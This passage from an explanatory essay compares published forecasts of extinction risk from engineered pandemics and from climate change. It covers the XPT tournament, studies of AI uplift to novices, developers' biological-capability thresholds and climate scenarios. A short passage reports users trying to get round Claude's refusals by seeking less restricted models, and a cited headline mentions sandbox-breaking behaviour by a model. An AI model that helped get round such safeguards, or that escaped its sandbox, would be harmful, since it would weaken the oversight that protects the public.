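The forecast probability of an engineered pandemic falls steeply as the death toll in the question rises. In the XPT, the median superforecaster gave a 4% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that the figure was 0.8% for more than 10% of humanity and 0.01% for extinction. The superforecasters therefore thought the smallest of these events 400 times as likely as extinction, though even that event would kill about 83 million people, more than three times the toll of Covid-19.

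### Why extinction is much harder than catastrophe

A pandemic that killed a tenth of today's population would leave more than seven billion people alive. It would have to kill over 99.9999% of humanity to leave fewer than 5,000, the tournament's cut-off for extinction. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017), the disease would have to reach remote populations, kill even people with rare genetic resistance, and overcome detection, treatment and other countermeasures.

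Disease has occasionally wiped out whole species, mostly amphibians but also a rat on Christmas Island. Some Native American peoples lost 86% to 98% of their populations to European diseases, especially where several diseases arrived at once. A worldwide loss of 98% would leave about 166 million people, far from extinction as the tournament defined it, but it could still be an existential catastrophe if the survivors never rebuilt.

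Millett and Snyder-Beattie, like Ord, worry mainly about deliberate design. No known disease combines the worst levels of deadliness, spread and resistance to treatment, but each occurs separately, and advances in biotechnology might let someone combine them. That person would also need a motive. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sought biological weapons to cause human extinction, but no such group has yet had the ability. Several states ran large biological weapons programmes in the 20th century, but there is no evidence that any of them tried to build a weapon that could end humanity.

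### The tournament's survey and Ord's 1 in 30

Worried about spreading dangerous information, the XPT's organisers asked about catastrophe and extinction from pathogens only in short surveys before and after the main tournament. The table gives the medians from the later survey, except for the two rows on 1% of humanity, which come from the main tournament.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Biological risk experts |
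|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity | 4% | 10.25% |
| Natural pathogen kills more than 1% | 3.63% | 8.14% |
| Engineered pathogen kills more than 10% | 0.8% | 3% |
| Natural pathogen kills more than 10% | 1% | 0.85% |
| Engineered pathogen causes extinction | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogen causes extinction | 0.0018% | 0.01% |

The experts and superforecasters differ by a factor of about four on whether an engineered pathogen will kill a tenth of humanity (about 800 million people), but by a factor of 100 on whether one will cause extinction. Most of their disagreement is therefore about whether such a catastrophe would lead to extinction. Dividing the medians suggests that the experts expected one in three engineered catastrophes to end in extinction, while the superforecasters expected about one in 80. The experts' ratio for natural pathogens was only one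 in 85, so they apparently think a designed disease would be much more likely to reach the last survivors.

The experts' 1% median comes from the later survey, which only seven of the tournament's 14 biological risk experts answered. Eight of the 14 were graduate students. The organisers had recruited partly through groups that work on existential risk. Williams's team told a reader that these experts were probably more worried than, for example, people at a global health security conference would be. The superforecasters' figures come from 73 people. Their median for extinction from engineered pathogens fell roughly tenfold between the first survey and the second, while the experts' rose slightly.

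Nobody gave written reasons for these forecasts, but teams explained their answers to related questions about bioweapons, laboratory escapes and smaller pandemics. Several teams calculated from past epidemics that a pathogen would have a 20% to 24% chance of killing more than 1% of humanity by 2100. Most forecasts for natural pathogens were well below that because of vaccines, antibiotics, disease surveillance and better general health. These defences could also limit an engineered pandemic, unless its designer had planned for them.

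Forecasters with low estimates doubted that anyone would want a disease as a weapon. They argued that a disease can't be aimed, that developing one is expensive and difficult, and that bioweapons have no real record of success. One struggled to see why a state would choose a bioweapon when it could use bullets, poisons or nuclear weapons. Forecasters with higher estimates replied that a weapon of mass destruction might appeal to a state without nuclear weapons, or to a group that wanted to kill everyone. They also expected technology to make more people able to create a dangerous pathogen, and several thought that attack would be easier than defence.

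The experts' forecasts for specific routes to disaster are hard to reconcile with their overall estimates. Their median forecast was that no bioweapon would kill 100,000 people by 2050, whereas the superforecasters' medians added up to about 0.19 such events. The experts also expected slightly fewer deadly laboratory escapes than the superforecasters. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for each route, or that the experts had other routes in mind, such as an AI releasing a pathogen. The experts may also have expected most of the danger to come after 2050.

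Ord's estimate of 1 in 30, or 3.3%, is about three times the experts' figure for extinction and 330 times the superforecasters'. He was forecasting any existential catastrophe by 2120, a broader question that could explain his whole difference with the experts but not his difference with the superforecasters. The superforecasters gave only a 0.8% chance of an engineered pandemic that kills more than a tenth of humanity, and a pandemic that permanently ended civilisation would almost certainly be that large. Even if every pandemic of that size led to permanent collapse, their risk would be about a quarter of Ord's, and the extra twenty years in his forecast are too few to close the gap.

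### Three estimates from 2017

Millett and Snyder-Beattie wanted to compare the value of preventing extinction with that of ordinary biosecurity work, so they only needed to estimate the risk to the nearest factor of ten. They did this in three ways.

One estimate comes directly from the 2008 Oxford survey, where the median respondent gave a 2% chance of extinction from an engineered pandemic by 2100. The bottom of the range is the survey's 0.05% figure for natural pandemics.

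Another estimate started from the risk of accidents in research on pathogens that could cause a pandemic. In 2015 the consultancy Gryphon Scientific had estimated a 0.002% to 0.1% chance per year that an accident in such research in the United States would start a pandemic. Millett and Snyder-Beattie used four steps to get from this figure to a chance of extinction.

1. They doubled the range, because Gryphon had judged deliberate misuse to be about as serious a risk as accidents.
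2. They multiplied it by four, on the assumption that a quarter of the world's relevant research happens in the United States. That gives a 0.016% to 0.8% chance of a pandemic each year.
3. They assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would lead to an existential catastrophe, which brings the annual risk down to between 0.0000016% and 0.00008%.
4. Over a hundred years, that comes to between 0.00016% and 0.008%.

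They also extrapolated from past violence, using the power law mentioned earlier. In data on terrorism with chemical and biological weapons, the share of attacks that kill at least *N* people is roughly *N*^(−0.5), so attacks that kill at least 100 times as many people are ten times rarer. For an *N* of five billion, the share is about 0.0014%. They assumed that there is one attack a year and that one in ten attacks on that scale would end in extinction, which gives a risk of 0.00014% a year, or 0.014% a century.

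For war, the exponent is −0.41, which implies that about one war in 10,000 would kill more than five billion people. The calculation then assumes a new war every two years, a 10% chance that biological weapons cause the deaths in a war that large, and a 10% chance that extinction follows. Multiplying these gives an extinction risk of 0.0001 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.00005% a year.

| Method | Risk per century | As odds |
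|---|---|---|
| Survey of conference participants | 0.05% to 2% | 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 50 |
| Research accidents and misuse | 0.00016% to 0.008% | 1 in 625,000 to 1 in 12,500 |
| Extrapolation from terrorism | 0.014% | 1 in 7,000 |
| Extrapolation from war | 0.005% | 1 in 20,000 |

The highest estimate is about 12,500 times the lowest. The survey's 2% is roughly 100 to 1,000 times the extrapolations from terrorism and war, and roughly 100 to 10,000 times the estimate from research accidents.

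Like the survey, the lower estimates rely on judgment, since each includes a guess at the step that matters most. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume that one pandemic in 10,000 would cause extinction, a figure they call "somewhat arbitrary" and meant to be very cautious. If they had assumed one in 100, the research estimate would be 0.016% to 0.8% a century, and its upper end would be close to the XPT experts' 1%. The extrapolation from terrorism is also fragile, because most biological attacks have killed nobody, and the anthrax letters of 2001 killed only five people. Changing the power law's exponent from −0.5 to −0.6 would cut the estimated chance of five billion deaths by a factor of nine.

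These calculations also assume that the future will resemble the past. Millett and Snyder-Beattie say the calculations leave out the main source of future risk, technology that puts advanced weapons within reach of many more people. This omission may help explain the split among later forecasters. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.01% is close to the extrapolations from history, while the estimates from the XPT's experts and Ord are much closer to the 2008 survey's.

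### Whether AI brings the danger forward

AI could break with the historical record by giving more people the skills to make a pathogen. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute. The participants were 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, most of them with doctorates, and 22 leading generalist forecasters. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, first overall and then under various assumptions about AI. That threshold is about 8,000 times smaller than 10% of humanity, so the estimates provide little direct evidence about extinction. The table shows the experts' medians, and the generalists' answers were similar.

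| Assumption | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test about solving problems in experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a flu virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards, AI companies would keep their most advanced models closed and stop users from getting round the models' restrictions, and major economies would require companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar material to screen customers and orders. The experts thought these measures together would remove nearly all of the added risk.

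If the annual risk rises fivefold, from 0.3% to 1.5%, the chance of at least one such epidemic reaches 3% in two years instead of ten.

Most of the experts expected AI to reach the abilities in the study between 2030 and 2040. By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had already matched the top team on the virology test. Given that result, the experts' forecasts, taken literally, implied a 1.5% risk for 2028. But a good score on a written test doesn't show that a model can guide an untrained person through laboratory work.

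Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this directly. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work alone on tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off.

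Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better at growing cells (69% succeeded, compared with 55%) and got further in nearly every stage the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times.

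So few people completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing them, a trial with this completion rate would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. The result is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not give novices an enormous benefit, but weak evidence that they gave none.

Participants also struggled to get good help from the models, which often gave wrong answers on the more technical tasks. Both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single AI model. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, and people are getting better at using them, so a similar trial today might find a larger effect. But Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials and let people attempt the tasks separately. A real attacker would have to arrange the laboratory and materials and make the steps work together.

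The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a new panel of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about the trial before the results were known. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Superforecasters came closest, with 8% and 16%, and virologists were furthest off, with 30% and 40%, but the groups were so small that the differences between them could be partly luck.

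The new panel put the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%, the same as the earlier panel, even though AI had by then passed the virology test. Its definition was also slightly broader, because an outbreak could qualify by causing $1 trillion of damage. The comparison is loose because the panels had different members, but it suggests that forecasters gave the test less weight once a model had passed it. The middle half of the answers spanned a 200-fold range, from 0.005% to 1%.

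After seeing the results, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The institute also asked what their estimate would be if a repeat of the trial with newer models found that 25% of the AI group succeeded and only 5% of the internet group did. The median answer was 0.7%. But their median forecast for the AI group's success rate was only 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030, though past forecasts have often underestimated the speed of AI progress.

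In late 2025, forecasters in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* gave a higher estimate, a 7% chance that human bioengineering would cause a major biological event before 2030. A risk of 0.3% a year would add up to only about 1.2% over four years. Much of the gap could be because the RAND question also counts epidemics among animals and plants.

Even a large improvement in novices' skills would raise the forecasters' estimates only moderately, because an attacker needs more than skill. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* models an attack in stages: how many people have the resources and the intent, how often they succeed technically and operationally, how likely an epidemic is to follow, and how many people it would kill. If AI makes technical success five times as likely but few people want to attempt an attack, the total risk stays low.

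Experts on AI and experts on biosecurity tend to focus on different stages of an attack. According to Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, AI researchers concentrate on how a model could help someone build a weapon, and often neglect why anyone would choose one that is slower, more expensive and harder to control than a bomb. Glenn Cross and Seth Carus raise a similar doubt about governments in a 2025 article, summarised by the Center for Global Security Research (2026), which argues that advances in biotechnology do not automatically lead to new state weapons programmes. These doubts are a good reason to expect few attacks, but they are less reassuring about extinction, because a single group that wants an uncontrollable weapon could be enough to cause it.

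### What AI developers report about their models

A pathogen that could kill nearly everyone would probably be beyond novices even with AI help, so they may not be the main concern for extinction risk. AI developers now also test whether their models could help experts. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with existing weapons. CB-2 covers help with new ones, and depends on whether a model could replace the rare expertise that a well-resourced team would need.

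In June 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 abilities but judged that it fell short of CB-2 (*System Card*, 2026). Anthropic called this a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, it reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty. OpenAI had earlier treated a much weaker system, ChatGPT agent, as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry as a precaution, though it acknowledged having no definitive evidence that the model deserved the label.

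Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, had not crossed CB-2 either. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes some of the evidence in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that teams of specialists would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their projects without the model, up from 8.4 days for the work done with Opus 5.5. But no team's report has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict, but he wants Anthropic to say what score would have crossed the threshold, and he doubts that this method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

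None of these levels is a probability. A model below CB-2 could still raise the risk of a large epidemic, and safeguards, if they held, might keep a model above it from ever helping an attacker. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the public version of the model, Fable 5.2, blocks most biology research tasks, and organisations must apply for access to the less restricted Mythos.

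People have already tried to get round such restrictions. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) describes five cases between late 2025 and mid-2026 in which Anthropic caught researchers, some from state-backed groups, using Claude for potentially dangerous biological work. In one case, a user whom Claude had refused tried to access less restricted models instead. Anthropic stressed that intent is hard to establish, because work on vaccines and treatments often uses the same methods as work on weapons. The cases show that trained scientists, whom the novice trial didn't study, are seeking this kind of help, though not that any of them was planning an attack.

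## Forecasts for climate change

Climate scientists publish projections of warming with dates and error bars, but hardly anyone has published a probability that climate change will cause human extinction. There are many forecasts of extinction from AI, though they aren't based on a comparable science.

The evidence on climate change gets weaker at each step from emissions to warming to harm. Scientists estimate emissions every year and know roughly how much warming to expect from them, but nobody has seen what 4°C of warming does to eight billion people. Most of the disagreement about extinction is therefore about how much harm a given amount of warming would do.

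### Emissions and warming by 2100

In October 2026 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) projected that current policies could warm the world by 2.8°C above pre-industrial levels by 2100 (Mail & Guardian, *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target*, 2026). A month later Climate Action Tracker, an independent project that follows government policies, projected 2.7°C (LBC, *World faces ‘irrecoverable overshoot’ on warming without rapid action*).

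| Assumption | UNEP | Climate Action Tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Current policies continue | 2.8°C | 2.7°C |
| Governments also keep their pledges for 2030 and 2035 | 2.6°C | 2.6°C |
| They also reach their net-zero targets | 2.1°C | 1.9°C |

These forecasts are conditional, since governments may do more or less than the projections assume. Climate Action Tracker's projection of warming under current policies was 3.6°C in 2015 but has stayed at 2.6°C or 2.7°C since 2021 (*little change in warming outlook now for four years*, 2025). The project's *As the climate crisis worsens, the warming outlook stagnates* (2024) gave a range of 2.2°C to 3.4°C around its central figure of 2.7°C.

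Warming of 4°C is outside that range but still possible. *Climate Change & Longtermism* (Halstead, 2022) put the chance at around 5% under current policies. RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), written for the US government, put it below 1%. Congress had asked about the next 30 years, which may explain part of the difference.

Researchers have also changed their minds about the highest emissions worth studying. *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026) explains that every few years, climate modelling groups run a coordinated set of simulations using several scenarios for future emissions. For over a decade, the highest was RCP8.5, later updated as SSP5-8.5. The number refers to 8.5 watts of extra heating per square metre of the Earth's surface in 2100. Many researchers described RCP8.5 as "business as usual", meaning the path the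 world would follow without climate policy.

The scenarios for the newest round, CMIP7, came out in April 2026. Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues, who designed them, wrote that emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5 "have become implausible", given the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent emissions (quoted in Pielke, 2026, *RCP8.5 is Officially Dead*). *The Retreat Continues* (Pielke, 2026) reports that fossil fuels release 7,380 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2100 in SSP5-8.5, but only 3,438 billion tonnes in the final version of the new High scenario. By UNEP's rule of thumb that every 200 billion tonnes adds about 0.1°C, the difference amounts to roughly 2°C of warming. Even the new High scenario assumes a sharp break from current political and technological trends.

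Roger Pielke, a long-standing critic of RCP8.5, concludes that tens of thousands of studies rest on "a foundation of sand". RealClimate's *Scenarios, schmenarios…* (2026) calls the change a routine update. Scenarios have to start from current emissions, so researchers replace them in every round. The designers of RCP8.5 also wanted to cover the full range of emissions in the published literature. Neither argument implies that such high emissions are likely. A study of how 5°C of warming would affect harvests can still be sound, but its results describe an extreme case, and anyone who presented them as the expected future was exaggerating the risk.

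### Climate sensitivity and its upper tail

Climate sensitivity is the warming that would eventually follow if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubled and then stayed at that level. The full warming takes centuries because the oceans heat up slowly. The IPCC's best estimate, from 2021, is 3°C, with a "likely" range of 2.5°C to 4°C, meaning at least a 66% chance that the true value is in that range.

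The range extends further above 3°C than below it because of feedbacks. Without them, a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 1.2°C. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground, which absorbs more sunlight. If each degree of warming causes a further fraction *f* of a degree, and that causes more in turn, the total is:

sensitivity = 1.2°C ÷ (1 − *f*)

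When *f* is 0.6, sensitivity is 3°C. Lowering *f* by 0.1 reduces sensitivity to 2.4°C, but raising it by 0.1 gives 4°C, and raising it by 0.2 gives 6°C. Errors of the same size in *f* therefore have much larger effects on the high side. This produces what statisticians call a fat upper tail, meaning that very high values are rare but much more likely than under an ordinary bell curve.

Suppose *f* follows a bell curve centred on 0.6, with a 66% chance of being between 0.5 and 0.7, which roughly matches the IPCC's range. There is then about a 3% chance that *f* is above 0.8, which would put sensitivity above 6°C. If sensitivity itself followed a bell curve, centred on 3°C and with the same chance of exceeding 4°C, the chance of exceeding 6°C would be only 0.2%. Evidence about ordinary cases can't show which curve is right at the extreme, and the same is true of the curves that researchers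 fit to past attacks and epidemics.

Emissions affect the chance of extreme warming even more than they affect the best estimate. Before industrialisation the air contained about 280 parts per million of carbon dioxide. If the level eventually settles at 560, double that, the best estimate of warming is 3°C and the chance of more than 6°C is 3%, as calculated above. If it settles at 700, the best estimate rises to 4°C, and warming would pass 6°C if sensitivity were above about 4.5°C, which has a 10% chance in this example. Keeping the level at 560 instead of 700 cuts the best estimate by a quarter and the chance of extreme warming by about 70%. This is one reason lower emissions forecasts have reduced estimates of the worst outcomes so much. The example ignores other greenhouse gases, and the full warming would arrive long after 2100.

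### The case for a low risk

The best-known estimate of existential risk from climate change is Ord's, which is 1 in 1,000 for the century to 2120. He looked for ways warming could directly end humanity or its prospects and found none that seemed likely, but he allowed for mechanisms that nobody has identified.

John Halstead's analysis, written as part of the research for MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, is longer, and its estimates are lower still. He argues that the most plausible direct route to extinction is a runaway greenhouse effect, in which warming feeds on itself until the planet is uninhabitable. Models suggest that this would require carbon dioxide above 3,000 parts per million at the very least, about seven times the level when he wrote. Halstead estimates that people could recover 1 to 3 trillion tonnes of carbon from fossil fuels, too little to reach that level.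 Some earlier studies assumed that 5 or even 10 trillion tonnes remained. If people somehow burned all the recoverable carbon, he expects about 7°C of warming, with a one in six chance of more than 9.5°C.

Halstead also looks at the geological record. The planet has been as much as 17°C hotter than now several times without a runaway effect that killed all life. Ecological disasters accompanied climate change before the Cretaceous, which began 145 million years ago, but have not accompanied hot periods since then. He built several models of the risk that climate change directly causes human extinction and struggled to get it above 1 in 100,000 over all time.

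Halstead treats food separately, because the survival of other species doesn't show that farming would survive. Studies of agriculture suggest that warming will reduce harvests, but that better technology will more than make up for it on average, so people will eat more per head than today even at 4°C. In the economic models he trusts most, the damage from 4°C is about 5% of global output. In others it is around 25%, but he thinks their statistical assumptions are questionable. The losses would fall mainly on poor countries in the tropics, some of which could end up poorer than they are now.

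He considers war between major powers the most important indirect danger. Crop failures could cause civil conflict, which could draw in other countries. He finds it hard to see how this would lead to war between the United States and Russia or China, but somewhat easier to see how it could lead to war between India and either Pakistan or China. His best guess for the indirect risk of existential catastrophe is about 1 in 100,000, and he struggles to get his estimate above 1 in 1,000. 80,000 Hours made a similar guess, that climate change contributes about 1 in 1,000 at most to other existential risks, according to a passage quoted in a discussion of its *climate change problem profile*.

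One commenter on *Summary of John Halstead's book-length report* agreed with Halstead's general direction but doubted that this kind of reasoning could justify more than 99.9% confidence. *The most important climate change uncertainty* argues that economic models that leave out war and mass migration can't show how likely war and mass migration are to cause a collapse, though it adds that this isn't evidence that the risk is high. Halstead admits that the models leave out conflict and tipping points. He estimates the risk of war with his own model, but says there is essentially no literature on many of its inputs. His estimate of 1 in 100,000 is therefore much less secure than the warming projections it builds on. His upper figure of 1 in 1,000 matches Ord's estimate and is easier to defend.

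### Climate Endgame and the dispute over it

*Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) makes the best-known case for taking the worst outcomes more seriously. It gives no probability of extinction. It argues that researchers know too little to be reassured, because studies have concentrated on 1.5°C and 2°C, the limits in the Paris climate agreement, and have mostly examined one kind of harm at a time. A text-mining study found that IPCC reports gave too little coverage to warming of 3°C or more, given its likelihood. In a review of 2,143 papers on climate and health, only 189 (9%) discussed in any depth the more extreme effects or wider crises such as famine, migration and conflict.

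Kemp and colleagues expect most of the danger to come from cascades, in which one failure causes the next. For example, a cyclone knocks out electricity, and a heatwave then kills people who can't cool their homes. On a larger scale, failed harvests could raise food prices around the world and lead governments to ban exports. Hungry people might then turn against weak governments, and the resulting conflicts could spread across borders. The 2007–2008 financial crisis spread through connected systems in a similar way. A model that adds up separate damage to crops, health and buildings would miss most of these knock-on effects.

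"Climate Endgame" cites estimates of how quickly crop losses and exposure to extreme heat could grow. In the four largest maize-producing regions, the chance of losing more than 10% of production in a given year rises from 7% at 2°C of warming to 86% at 4°C. About 30 million people now live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C. Under a medium-high scenario for emissions and population, that would rise to around 2 billion by 2070, many of them in countries that are already politically fragile.

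Climate change contributed to the decline of some past societies and played a part in all five great mass extinctions. A hotter climate could make it harder to recover from a nuclear war or pandemic, even if people could cope with it in normal times. Kemp and colleagues call this a latent risk. Forecasters who rate each danger separately could easily leave this risk out.

Emissions might also be a poor guide to warming. Thawing permafrost and burning forests release extra carbon. One simulation also suggests that low clouds over the oceans could break up at very high carbon dioxide levels, adding about 8°C of warming. Halstead considers this one of the most worrying possibilities, but he puts the threshold at about 1,200 parts per million and finds it hard to describe a plausible path to that level. Kemp and colleagues wrote that the world could approach the threshold by the end of the century,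 but that is much less likely under the CMIP7 scenarios.

Some of their other evidence is also weaker than it looks. They say the IPCC gives an 18% chance that climate sensitivity is above 4.5°C. That is hard to reconcile with the IPCC's likely range, which leaves at most about a 17% chance of a value above 4°C if values above and below the range are equally likely. The projection of 2 billion people in extreme heat uses SSP3-7.0, a scenario that assumes heavy coal use and no climate policy.

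In *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022) agreed that catastrophe should be studied but thought researchers already gave too much attention to implausible futures. The high-emissions scenarios RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5 made up about half of all scenario mentions in the IPCC's recent reports on climate impacts. They considered SSP2-4.5 a more plausible high scenario, with 2.1°C to 3.5°C of warming by 2100 and projected damage of about 2% to 15% of global output. Even in a pessimistic economic scenario, income per person more than doubles in most countries. They also warned that talk of doom can itself do harm, as exaggerated fears of overpopulation did in the 1960s and 1970s by contributing to forced sterilisations and abortions.

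Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Burgess et al*, answered that counting mentions of a high-emission scenario doesn't measure how well researchers have studied catastrophe. A paper can use RCP8.5 to project rice yields without considering famine or war. They accepted that emissions as high as SSP5-8.5 looked unlikely, but said the same temperatures could occur if the climate responded more strongly or emissions continued for longer. They also objected to equating catastrophe with high warming, because a fragile society could collapse at a lower temperature.

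In their reply they divide the risk into five layers: emissions, the response of the climate, the impacts, the fragility of societies, and how people react. If each layer independently had a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe, the chance that at least one would fail is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. They chose the 99% to illustrate how small risks add up, so the 5% isn't an estimate. At 99.9% per layer, the total would be about 0.5%. They note that the layers aren't independent. But if the 1% for each layer already allows for the effects of the others, those connections can't raise the total above 5%, and if the layers always failed together it would be only 1%. The calculation also counts high emissions alone as a catastrophe, which is doubtful because emissions do their damage through the later layers.

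Burgess and colleagues were right about the scenarios, as the 2026 revision shows. Kemp and colleagues have the better argument on cascades, because researchers studying very high emissions haven't produced a good account of how food shortages, state failure and war would combine. Without one, confidence that the risk is tiny is harder to justify, but that isn't evidence for any particular higher estimate.

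### Tipping points

A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a change in part of the climate system becomes self-sustaining and hard to reverse. Forecasts of tipping points sometimes come with dates, which makes them look like forecasts of catastrophe. The best-known example involves the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC), a system of currents that carries warm, salty water north. The water cools, sinks and flows back south at depth. Meltwater from Greenland and extra rain make the surface water less salty and so less dense. Less of it then sinks, and the circulation weakens.

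In 2023 Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen of the University of Copenhagen estimated that the AMOC would collapse around the middle of this century, with a 95% range of 2025 to 2095. Direct measurements of the current began only in 2004, so they used sea-surface temperatures south of Greenland since 1870 as a substitute. As a system nears a tipping point, it recovers more slowly from small disturbances, so its fluctuations grow larger and last longer. The Ditlevsens found both changes in the temperature record and calculated when the trend would reach the point of collapse.

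Critics doubted that surface temperatures record the current well enough, and that the current would approach collapse in the simple way the Ditlevsens' model assumes. In 2024 Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues tested how much such predictions depend on the data and assumptions used. Their dates for an AMOC collapse ranged from 2050 to 8065. The Ditlevsens' 95% range is therefore misleading, because it covers the statistical uncertainty within one model but not the chance that the model is wrong.

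The IPCC concluded in 2021, with medium confidence, that the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) would not collapse abruptly before 2100. Two studies from 2025 seem to disagree about what happens under strong warming. Jonathan Baker and colleagues examined 34 climate models under extreme conditions and found that the AMOC weakened but never stopped completely, because winds over the Southern Ocean kept drawing deep water to the surface. Sybren Drijfhout and colleagues found that, in simulations that continue past 2100, the northern part of the AMOC shut down in 70% of runs with high emissions, 37% with intermediate emissions and 25% with low emissions.

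Much of the conflict comes from the definition of collapse, because Drijfhout and colleagues counted a circulation reduced to a weak remnant as shut down. Their percentages are shares of model runs, not probabilities, since the models have faults in common. Still, the results suggest that a forecast ending in 2100 could miss much of the risk. Halstead reported that models give a 1% to 5% chance of collapse at 4°C, and added that the models probably understate it. Bill Hare, who leads the research group Climate Analytics, said that even 2.6°C would likely trigger a collapse, according to Common Dreams' *'Little to No Measurable Progress' on Climate* (2025). He gave no date or percentage.

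The world could pass a climate tipping point without humanity going extinct. An AMOC collapse would cool and dry the lands around the North Atlantic and probably weaken the monsoons in India and West Africa, on which hundreds of millions of people depend for food. It could be among the worst disasters in history and still leave billions of people alive. If a collapse had a 50% chance of happening, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to extinction if it did, the risk of extinction by this route would be 1 in 2,000. The harm can also come long after the tipping point is passed. Kemp and colleagues cite a model in which about 2°C of warming starts the irreversible loss of the West Antarctic ice sheet. That loss could raise the seas by several metres, but the rise would take a century or more.

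### The actuaries' death tolls

Some of the most alarming numbers come from *Planetary Solvency*, a January 2025 report by Britain's Institute and Faculty of Actuaries and the University of Exeter. It links warming of 2°C or more by 2050 with over 2 billion deaths, and 3°C or more with over 4 billion. News reports often repeated the 4 billion figure without saying that it assumed 3°C of warming by 2050. At the recent pace of about a quarter of a degree per decade, the world would reach roughly 2°C in 2050, so warming would have to speed up a lot to reach 3°C by then.

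The actuaries' general approach has a good rationale. *The risk of climate ruin* (Bettis, Dietz and Silver, 2016) compares climate policy with the regulation of insurance companies, which have to hold enough capital to protect against their own ruin. The regulator first decides how much risk of ruin is acceptable, and the company then has to stay within that limit. On this view, governments should pay more attention to the worst plausible outcome than to the most likely one.

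That is a reason to study the worst cases, but it doesn't support a particular death toll. The main criticism of the figures is that they don't come from a model of how people would die. They are round shares of the world's population, a quarter and a half, that mark levels of severity in a table of risks. *Climate Endgame* also uses a quarter as its threshold for a global catastrophe.

The lower figure matters more, because 2°C by mid-century is a realistic prospect. Even spread over the 75 years to 2100, 2 billion deaths would mean about 27 million a year. The World Health Organization projects 250,000 additional deaths a year, less than a hundredth of that, though it counts only a few causes. The Lancet Commission's figure for the worse climate future, 1.89 billion healthy years lost, is less than one year for each of the actuaries' 2 billion deaths. Willis and colleagues judged that 2°C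 would be catastrophic for some places and regions but not for the world as a whole. A cascade of the kind Kemp and colleagues describe could make these lower estimates wrong, but *Planetary Solvency* doesn't show that 2°C would set one off.

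## How to put the estimates on one scale

The actuaries' 2 billion deaths, Ord's 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and the 10% that LEAP's experts gave for AI under rapid progress describe different events, over different periods, on different assumptions. Arithmetic can remove some of these differences. For the others, a reader has to find another forecast or accept that the two can't be compared. The steps work best in this order:

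1. Match the outcome. No calculation converts the death of a tenth of humanity into extinction.
2. Match the horizon. Annual hazards, explained below, can often bring two forecasts to the same date.
3. Match the condition. A forecast that assumes rapid AI progress can't stand next to one that assumes nothing.
4. Check what each forecaster counted under each risk.
5. Compare the numbers.

A few pairs of forecasts need almost no adjustment. Hadshar lists an estimate by James Fodor, a critic of Ord's book, that puts the chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120 at 0.0005%. Ord's estimate for the same event and date is 10%, so nearly all of the 20,000-fold gap reflects disagreement about the risk.

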